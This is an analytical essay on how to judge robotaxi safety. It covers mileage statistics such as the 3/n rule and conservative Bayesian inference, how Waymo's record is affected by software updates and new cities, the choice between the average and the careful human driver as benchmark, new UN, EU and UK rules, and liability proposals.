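In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At four million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million, the figure Kalra and Paddock's paper is known for, in early July. But that figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths and has used the same software on the same kinds of road throughout. At the current pace, reaching 5 billion miles would take more than another 20 years.

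These calculations echo an older argument about aircraft software. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, asked how to test software that should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Failure-free testing alone therefore can't establish a rate that low in practice, which engineers call the problem of ultra-high reliability.

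Littlewood and Strigini put the point in terms of the future. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. For a system with n failure-free miles, the chance of another s is roughly

n ÷ (n + s).

If some kind of disaster has never happened in 271 million miles, then on this reasoning there is an even chance that it will happen in the next 271 million. Waymo would cover that distance in about 16 months, and a fleet ten times the size would cover it in seven weeks. As the fleet grows, the same record gives less reassurance about the coming year.

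This argument is deliberately bleak, because it assumes total ignorance at the start. Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it.

### Adding what engineers knew before the road test

Bayesian methods combine earlier knowledge with test results. An assessor begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible rate. If an assessor picks a prior for convenience, that choice can determine the result, especially when there have been few or no failures.

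Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this fleet is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". The method then searches all the priors consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as people is

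θA ÷ (θA + (1 − θ)B), with A = e^(−εn) and B = e^(−pn),

where θ is the assessor's starting confidence, ε is the target death rate (1.09 per 10 billion miles) and p is the human rate. The worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a fleet that is barely worse than people, because that is the hardest kind of bad fleet to expose.

Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90% starting confidence with no deaths. The other entries follow from their method.

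| Starting confidence that the target is met | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.5 billion |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is safe enough needs a quarter of the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The conclusion then depends mostly on the assessor's starting belief rather than on road testing.

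The last column requires so many miles because, in the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief, the fleet is either almost perfect or slightly worse than human drivers, and a death nearly rules out the first possibility. The number of miles depends on how good "almost perfect" is, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles to allow for unavoidable mechanical failures. If they had chosen one in 10¹², an assessor who started at 90% would need about 920 million miles after one death rather than 1.6 billion. Nobody can measure either rate, so the column shows that a single death would greatly increase the miles needed, but not exactly by how much.

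Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong starting confidence could come from a simple backup system that does not use machine learning, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. This is sensible, but Butler and Finelli objected to similar claims about backups in aircraft. The benefit of a backup depends on how often it fails at the same moment as the main system, and proving that this almost never happens takes as much testing as proving the original claim. A backup that can only stop the car would also help little if the car came upon a mattress in the road at 65 mph.

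The starting confidence plays the same role as the examiner's prior knowledge of teenagers. For software, it has to come from the engineering, including some argument that the training data cover the conditions that matter. So a developer who relies on mileage instead of completeness still has to make part of that argument, at least for claims about deaths.

Assessors also need more than a count of failures, and crash totals give even less detail than that. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying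 to be cautious.

### New software and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the miles were driven by the vehicle under assessment, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. The strictest position is that miles from earlier releases don't count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this position on test miles, holding that they support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and asks for some road testing of each version.

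Waymo's fleet drives about 35 million miles in two months. If a software version stayed on the road that long and nobody died, the 3 ÷ n bound would still be 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. On the strict view, then, a developer that updates its software regularly can never show from crash statistics alone that its current version is less deadly than human drivers.

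Ignoring the miles driven before an update seems wasteful when the update changes very little. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much those miles should count. In their example, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for the assessor with 90% starting confidence. The number of miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

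| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death | Time at four million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | About 42 weeks |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving. If the assessor is only 80% confident that it is as safe, it needs more miles than the old version did, even though the assessor now has extra evidence. This happens because the assessor had an independent reason to trust the old version, such as a verified backup, but trusts the new one only by comparison. An assessor who could verify the new version directly would do better to assess it from scratch.

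Developers have good reason to expect most releases to be improvements, but 99% confidence that a particular release is one is hard to justify. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars more likely to drive past stopped school buses, and the problem didn't show up in the crash rate because it hadn't caused any crashes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) studied 51 months of records of how often Waymo's test drivers took over from the software. In a later paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that trends in such records are useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe, because one bad update can break the trend and the forecast won't change until something goes wrong.

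The same table applies to a new city if "no worse than the old version" is replaced with "no worse there". Waymo's own record in new cities is fairly reassuring. Its cars had between 0.23 and 0.32 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles in each of the five cities it reports, including the newer ones, Austin and Atlanta. The Atlanta figure comes from only two crashes, but even the top of its 95% interval, about 0.84, is well below the human benchmark there of 2.77. Teoh and colleagues also note that their result, 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, is close to the 64% and 55% in earlier studies of older software. The methods differed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the software has not become much worse as the service has grown.

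Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations. Waymo has successfully expanded to four new locations since it began in Phoenix. A company whose expansions failed half the time would still succeed four times in a row about 6% of the time, so this record alone can't justify 99% confidence in the next expansion. Some expansions also involve bigger changes than others. For example, Liu and colleagues report that Waymo plans to launch in London, where traffic drives on the left.

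Crash risk in snow is even harder to estimate, because none of the five cities gets much snow. With almost no miles in snow, n is close to zero and the 3 ÷ n rule gives no useful bound. An average from cities with little snow can also be badly misleading. If 5% of a fleet's miles in a new city were on snow, and it crashed 20 times as often per mile on snow as on clear roads, its overall crash rate would nearly double. The evidence for rain is also limited. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and nobody published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads.

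A person who passes a driving test in Phoenix can move to Minneapolis in January and drive through snow the same day. Someone making the licensing argument would ask why software should have to prove more. One reason is that people have moved to snowy places for as long as there have been cars, so the state knows roughly what to expect of them. Another is that the person is still the same driver, whereas a developer would probably change the sensors and software for snow, so the car and the place would change together. The person can also slow down when they feel the wheels slip, and will be better at driving in snow by the end of the week. Still, nobody asks newcomers for evidence that they can drive in snow, and they may drive badly on the first icy morning.

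Unlike the newcomer, a developer can begin with a few cars, or with a human ready to take over. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and others that turns this into a rule, in which the safe miles driven so far determine how much further the fleet may drive before the next review. In a simple version based on Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a regulator that wanted a 90% chance of no disaster before the next review would let a fleet with n disaster-free miles drive n ÷ 9 more. After nine million miles, it could drive another million. As under graduated licensing, driving is most limited at the start, when people know least about the fleet.

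### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Rare events may matter less than this suggests if most crashes happen on ordinary days. The figure of over 90% that Liu and colleagues cite for automated vehicles comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 crashes involving partly automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones.

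The figure seems to come from subtracting two of Abdel-Aty and Ding's percentages from 100%, which leaves about 93%. About 5% of the automated-vehicle crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident, such as spilled cargo, had disrupted traffic, and another 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving.

The sample is a poor match for robotaxis. In 1,001 of the 2,100 crashes, the vehicle had only driver assistance, which needs a human to supervise it. The other 1,099 involved vehicles with automated driving systems, but a person was driving in 72% of the cases where one of these vehicles ran into the back of another car.

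Abdel-Aty and Ding separate driver assistance from automated driving systems, and report that the share of crashes at roadworks and disrupted places was 7.48% higher for driver assistance. If they mean percentage points, as they appear to, the shares are about 9% for driver assistance and between 1% and 2% for automated driving systems, compared with 1.3% for human drivers. The share for automated driving systems was therefore about the same as for human drivers, and an even larger share of these systems' crashes happened in ordinary conditions than Liu and colleagues suggest.

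"Ordinary" is a broad label, though. It leaves out weather, and 11% of all the automated-vehicle crashes happened in rain. It also describes the road rather than the event, so a crash database can put a very rare event in the same category as a bump at a traffic light. When another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, the street was ordinary, but few drivers will ever see such a crash.

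The large share of crashes that happen in ordinary conditions supports the licensing argument a little, because a developer could prevent most crashes without coming close to completeness. But a scraped bumper and a death each add one to a crash count, and most of the robotaxi crashes in the IIHS study were too minor to report to the police. The share of minor crashes that happen in ordinary conditions is weak evidence about what will cause deaths.

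The share of crashes caused by rare events will also change as vehicles improve. Suppose a fleet has 93 ordinary crashes and 7 caused by rare events. If engineers remove nine-tenths of the ordinary crashes and none of the others, about 9 ordinary crashes remain and rare events cause 43% of the total.

Engineers are likely to make progress in roughly that order. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it on small batches of examples, and if only one example in a million is dangerous, nearly every batch contains none. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the adjustments is then at least a million times higher than if engineers had used only the dangerous examples. Each improvement makes the remaining failures rarer, and so harder to learn from and to count. Tests of routine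 driving would then catch a shrinking share of those failures.

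## Which human driver should set the standard

Some people who cite the driving licence as a standard conclude that automated vehicles need only crash less often than humans. The human crash rate is usually an average of all driving, including driving by people who were drunk, texting or half asleep. A fleet can beat that average and still fall short of two stricter standards that regulators and companies also use. One is a driver who is sober and always watching the road. The other is the law's careful and competent driver, who also slows down before trouble starts.

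### The average, the attentive driver and the careful driver

Drunk drivers raise the average death rate substantially. According to NHTSA, drivers over the legal alcohol limit are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If they drive 1% of the miles, the other 99% of miles account for 70% of the deaths, so the death rate for everyone else is about 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or 71% of the average. An automated fleet that was 20% safer than the average would therefore have a death rate about 13% higher than that of those other drivers. The 1% is a guess, but a smaller share would hardly change the result.

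A fleet must also drive further to show that it meets a stricter benchmark. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the American average, and about 390 million to show that it matches drivers who are not drunk. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a German estimate that it would take 6.62 billion kilometres to prove that a vehicle is about twice as safe as human drivers. They add that the distance would grow if the statistics left out drivers who were not careful and competent.

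Waymo's researchers avoid the need for such distances by simulating an attentive driver, which they call NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). The model driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and its reaction time varies. Engineers mark the moment when another road user first does something a driver would not expect, and the moment when the danger has become unmistakable. The longer the gap between them, the later the model responds, so it reacts sooner to a car that shoots out of a side road than to one that creeps out.

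In 2022 Waymo reported simulating a small set of real fatal crashes, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either its software or the model driver. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is a stricter test than a comparison with an average driver, since no real person watches the road all the time. But the model driver takes over at whatever speed the car was already going, as in Waymo's calculation for the child in Santa Monica, and a careful person might have slowed down earlier.

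Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. This standard describes how people ought to drive, so nobody can find the competent and careful driver's crash rate by counting crashes.

The legal standard makes no allowance for beginners either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner who had injured her instructor to the standard of a skilled and experienced driver. British examiners don't expect novices to drive that well to pass, but a civil court will expect it of a novice who crashes the next day. People who ask for automated vehicles to be treated like new drivers are usually thinking only of the much lower standard of the licensing test.

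### Turning a careful driver into numbers

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else, ready to take over when the car signals. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, have applied it since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Under paragraph 5.1.1, in Lexploria's copy, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

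The regulation describes two models of a competent and careful driver for deciding which collisions are preventable. Wang and colleagues explain that testers first use recorded traffic to find the range of speeds and gaps a car is likely to meet, then simulate the model driver across that range and note where it crashes. The automated car should avoid at least the crashes that the model avoids.

Japanese experts built the first model from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The table applies these figures to a case in which the other car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower and holds its speed. The second column shows a hypothetical machine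 that has the same brakes but reacts in 0.2 seconds.

| | Model driver | Fast machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before braking starts | 1.15 s | 0.2 s |
| Gap used up during the delay | 11.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Gap used up while the brakes build | 5.5 m | 5.5 m |
| Gap used up at full braking | 3.9 m | 3.9 m |
| Smallest gap that avoids a crash | 21 m | 11.5 m |

If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the model driver hits it with a speed difference of about 33 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable for a competent person, although the fast machine could have avoided it. The next sentence of the paper requires the system in such cases to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid "without causing another one". The human driver therefore sets only a minimum, and a machine that can react faster has to do so.

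The second model is based on defensive drivers, who ease off early so that they never need to brake hard. This is closer to what "careful" means. Wang and colleagues interpret carefulness as noticing risk in time, and competence as skill in a critical moment. They warn that a model driver who is too careful would make the automated car too timid to be useful.

The two models cover cars that cut in, cars that brake, and cars that leave the lane and uncover something slower ahead. Both can brake but not steer around an obstacle. They can't be used to judge how a vehicle responds to a stopped school bus or a police officer's hand signal, which any careful driver has to deal with. A manufacturer whose vehicle passes every comparison with the model driver may still have to do most of the work of showing that it drives carefully.

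The law doesn't blame drivers for events that no reasonable driver could have foreseen, so it doesn't require them to prepare for everything. The same excuse can fairly apply to an automated vehicle. But it doesn't cover events that a reasonable person would have foreseen, such as a flapping mattress coming off a car roof. If the software doesn't anticipate such an event, its developer can't plead that the event was rare.

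### What newer rules say

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves entirely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the draft's central principle, that a system may not create unreasonable risk and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The forum wrote two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, and reports that at least two rounds of amendments will follow.

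In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to treaty members on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

The rules leave manufacturers to define the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats this driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or with a description of good driving behaviour, or combine the two, and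 the guidance does not favour any of these approaches.

This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could meet the same requirement by assuming quite different human drivers. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Much will therefore depend on how officials judge the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that regulators may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't persuade them.

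The European Union's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, dates from 2022 and offers a number. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and of the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles. As an indication, the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Wang and colleagues explain that a rate per hour avoids the influence of speed. The strictness per mile then varies instead:

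| Average speed | Miles driven in 10 million hours, for one death |
| --- | --- |
| 15 mph | 150 million |
| 30 mph | 300 million |
| 60 mph | 600 million |

American drivers had about one death per 92 million miles in 2013. A vehicle that met the European figure at 30 mph would be more than three times as safe. Its margin over European drivers would be smaller, because they have fewer deaths per mile than Americans. The target per mile is much easier for a slow city shuttle than for a car on a motorway.

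Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the legal standard for human drivers to automated vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. Vehicles could meet one aim without the other. Even if each drove as well as a careful person, they could make the roads more dangerous overall by adding a great deal of traffic. Vehicles slightly better than the average driver could improve overall safety without driving carefully. In 2025 the government called for evidence on how to write the principles, and it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

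American federal law doesn't specify a human driver to compare automated vehicles with. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional committee that the federal vehicle safety standards don't cover how safely a computer drives. The underlying statute protects the public against "unreasonable risk" from a vehicle's design or performance, and lets NHTSA order recalls after a defect appears.

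The United States belongs to the treaty behind the global technical regulation, and its representatives praised the draft. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the text would be workable and whether it conflicted with American standards. Each member must still put the rules through its own national process, and can decline them by explaining why in writing.

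Federal effort in the first half of 2026 went largely into removing rules, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA asked, for example, which vehicle standards no longer serve a safety purpose. The congressional committee quoted in NHTSA's *Report to Congress* wants the agency to modernise its rules quickly so that the country doesn't "cede leadership" to competitors. An American robotaxi company therefore has no federal pass mark to meet before deployment, whether based on the average driver or a better one.

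### The double-standard complaint

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the road safety offices of American states, thinks the public expects too much of automated vehicles. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins says people expect these vehicles to make no mistakes while "quietly accepting a human driving record" of more than 36,000 American deaths a year. He wants the standard to be progress rather than perfection, as it was for seat belts and airbags, and he objects to judging the technology by one viral video.

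Adkins has a fair point about toleration, since states let adults skip the training they require of teenagers and have not adopted every measure that would save lives. But none of the rules described above requires flawless driving, and the law punishes bad human driving with fines, bans and sometimes prison. When a fleet shares software, one crash is also stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than a person's crash is about other human drivers.

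The airbag comparison partly undermines his argument. Early airbags saved lives overall, but they killed some children and small adults who would otherwise have survived the crash. NHTSA kept airbags because of the lives they saved, but it treated these deaths as a defect to fix and changed its rules in the late 1990s to make airbags less dangerous to children and small adults.

Teoh and colleagues, whose study Adkins praised, are more cautious about what it shows. They write that a lower crash rate than people's alone "does not mean an L4 deployment is 'safe'" (L4, or level 4, means a vehicle that needs no human driver within set limits). Their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it compares the cars with how people actually drive on average, rather than how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate, and used the average partly because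 researchers can calculate it quickly.

Whether Waymo's cars meet the standard can depend on which human driver sets it. Suppose, as a guess, that a careful and competent driver has 75% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Waymo's cars would do better than that careful driver on the company's own benchmark, which puts them 82% below the average, but worse on the corrected IIHS benchmark, which puts them 70% below. They do far better than the average driver on both benchmarks, but most of the new laws name the careful and competent driver.

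### What waiting costs

The best-known argument for using the average driver as the standard is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies in hundreds of possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the vehicles would improve and spread. Allowing the vehicles earlier saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of these futures. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

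The case for deploying automated vehicles early depends heavily on whether time on the road helps engineers improve them. Suppose automated vehicles do a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise cause 3,600 of Adkins's 36,000 deaths a year. Vehicles that are 10% safer would save 360 lives a year, and vehicles that are 75% safer would save 2,700. If engineers need ten years to get from the first to the second, starting early saves 3,600 lives over the decade. If the early miles also help them finish three years sooner, that saves another 7,020.

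Starting early could also do harm on a similar scale. If an early crash turned the public against the technology and kept the better vehicles off the road for two years, 5,400 lives would be lost, more than the early start had saved without the faster learning. This has some precedent. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian and the Cruise crash in San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

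The calculation also assumes that automated vehicles replace average driving. By the earlier estimate, drivers who are not drunk have 71% of the average death rate, so a fleet at 90% of the average would cause about 27% more deaths than they do if it replaced only them. On the same assumptions, drunk drivers have about 30 times the average death rate, so the fleet would start to save lives once about one in 150 of the miles it replaced would otherwise have been driven drunk. Robotaxis that carry people home from bars probably exceed that share easily, but robotaxis that replace professional taxi drivers on weekday mornings may not.

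Kalra and Groves's work is still strong evidence against demanding near-perfection. It is weaker evidence that the average human driver is the right threshold, because so much depends on who stops driving and how people react to the first deaths. Arguments about a 10% margin matter little for a fleet whose crash rate is as far below the average as Waymo's appears to be.

### One negligent act

In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that comparing overall losses can help judge safety over the long term. But they argue that the comparison only weakly justifies deploying now and can hide risk shifted from one group to another.

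A fleet might, for example, cut deaths over some distance like this:

| | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in vehicles | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

An automated fleet could cause 30% fewer deaths in total than average human drivers but twice as many pedestrian deaths. Pedestrians would get none of the convenience and would never have agreed to the trade-off. These numbers are invented, and nothing in Waymo's published record suggests such a shift, though its figures for cyclists depend on a disputed benchmark. A regulator could catch this problem by requiring a separate comparison for each group of road users. The average driver would remain the standard, but the company could not offset more deaths in one group with fewer in another.

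Koopman and Widen propose judging each crash that an automated vehicle causes by what a reasonable human driver, attentive and unimpaired, would have done in the same situation. If the vehicle handled the risk as well as that driver would have, its maker owes nothing for the driving. Otherwise the maker is liable, however good the fleet's record is. Courts already treat human drivers this way, and someone who runs a red light and hits a person can't escape liability by proving thirty years of safe driving.

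In his testimony, Koopman asks Congress to write this into law as a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A "computer driver" would owe the same duty as a human driver in any situation, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. Without that duty, an injured person may have to sue over a defective product, which can mean hiring experts to find a fault in millions of lines of software or a neural network. With it, the injured person would mainly have to show what the car did wrong, such as running a red light. Koopman wants product liability to be a last resort and wants to stop companies from blaming a human in the car for a failure that the technology started.

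A defender of the average driver as the standard can reply that machines make different mistakes from people. Suppose a fleet avoids 90 of the 100 crashes that human drivers would have had and adds five that no competent person would have had. Those five look inexcusable when judged individually, but a regulator who banned the fleet over them would bring back the 90 it avoids. This is a good objection to making the reasonable driver a condition for deployment, but a much weaker one to using that driver to decide who pays. The company would pay for at most 15 crashes, whereas human drivers and their insurers had paid for most of the 100, so a company whose fleet is really safer can afford to be liable for its negligence.

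Koopman also rejects the premise that human driving is a fixed, terrible baseline. The American average of about one death per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, old cars and badly designed roads. He lists cheaper ways to reduce the death rate, such as getting more people to wear seat belts and use public transport. In 2023 he said there was no independently vetted data showing that automated driving improves safety. The IIHS study has since provided some for one company, but it compares that company only with the average he criticises.

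### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys support Adkins's claim that people ask more of machines, but not the idea that everyone expects perfection. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's.

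Alexandr Wang's guess of ten times falls between the two. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the lower demand, though it is measured against the more favourable benchmark. Nobody could verify the higher demand for deaths, because it would mean about one death in 9 billion miles. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 27 billion miles without a death to show this, which would take more than 130 years at Waymo's current pace.

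In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identify two biases that lead people to want automated vehicles to be much safer than the average driver. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a person over a machine that does the job as well or better. The other is the better-than-average effect. Most people think they drive more safely than most others, so a car only somewhat safer than average looks to them like a step down. The researchers found both biases hard to change. Michael Nees makes the same point in *Safer than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe than Me)?* (2019) about the slogan "safer than a human driver", which can only mean safer than the average one.

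Some people who think they drive better than average are right. If nine drivers out of ten have one crash each over some distance and the tenth has 11, the average is two, and 90% of drivers are better than average. Real crash rates are less lopsided, but a small group of drunk and reckless drivers does pull the average up. A sober, attentive person who accepts a ride from a machine 10% safer than the average may therefore be taking on more risk than by driving. That person can reasonably ask for a machine several times safer, and bias isn't needed to explain the request. It is less reasonable to require the same for everyone else's rides, including those of people who would otherwise drive home drunk.

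Most survey respondents have also probably never ridden in an automated vehicle, and their demands may soften with experience. But separate experiments suggest that people could still judge crashes severely. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes in which one vehicle was not at fault. Participants paid more attention to that vehicle when it was automated, and more readily imagined how it might have avoided the crash. They then held its maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. If juries reason this way, companies will face claims over crashes that neither Waymo's model driver nor the law's careful driver could have prevented.
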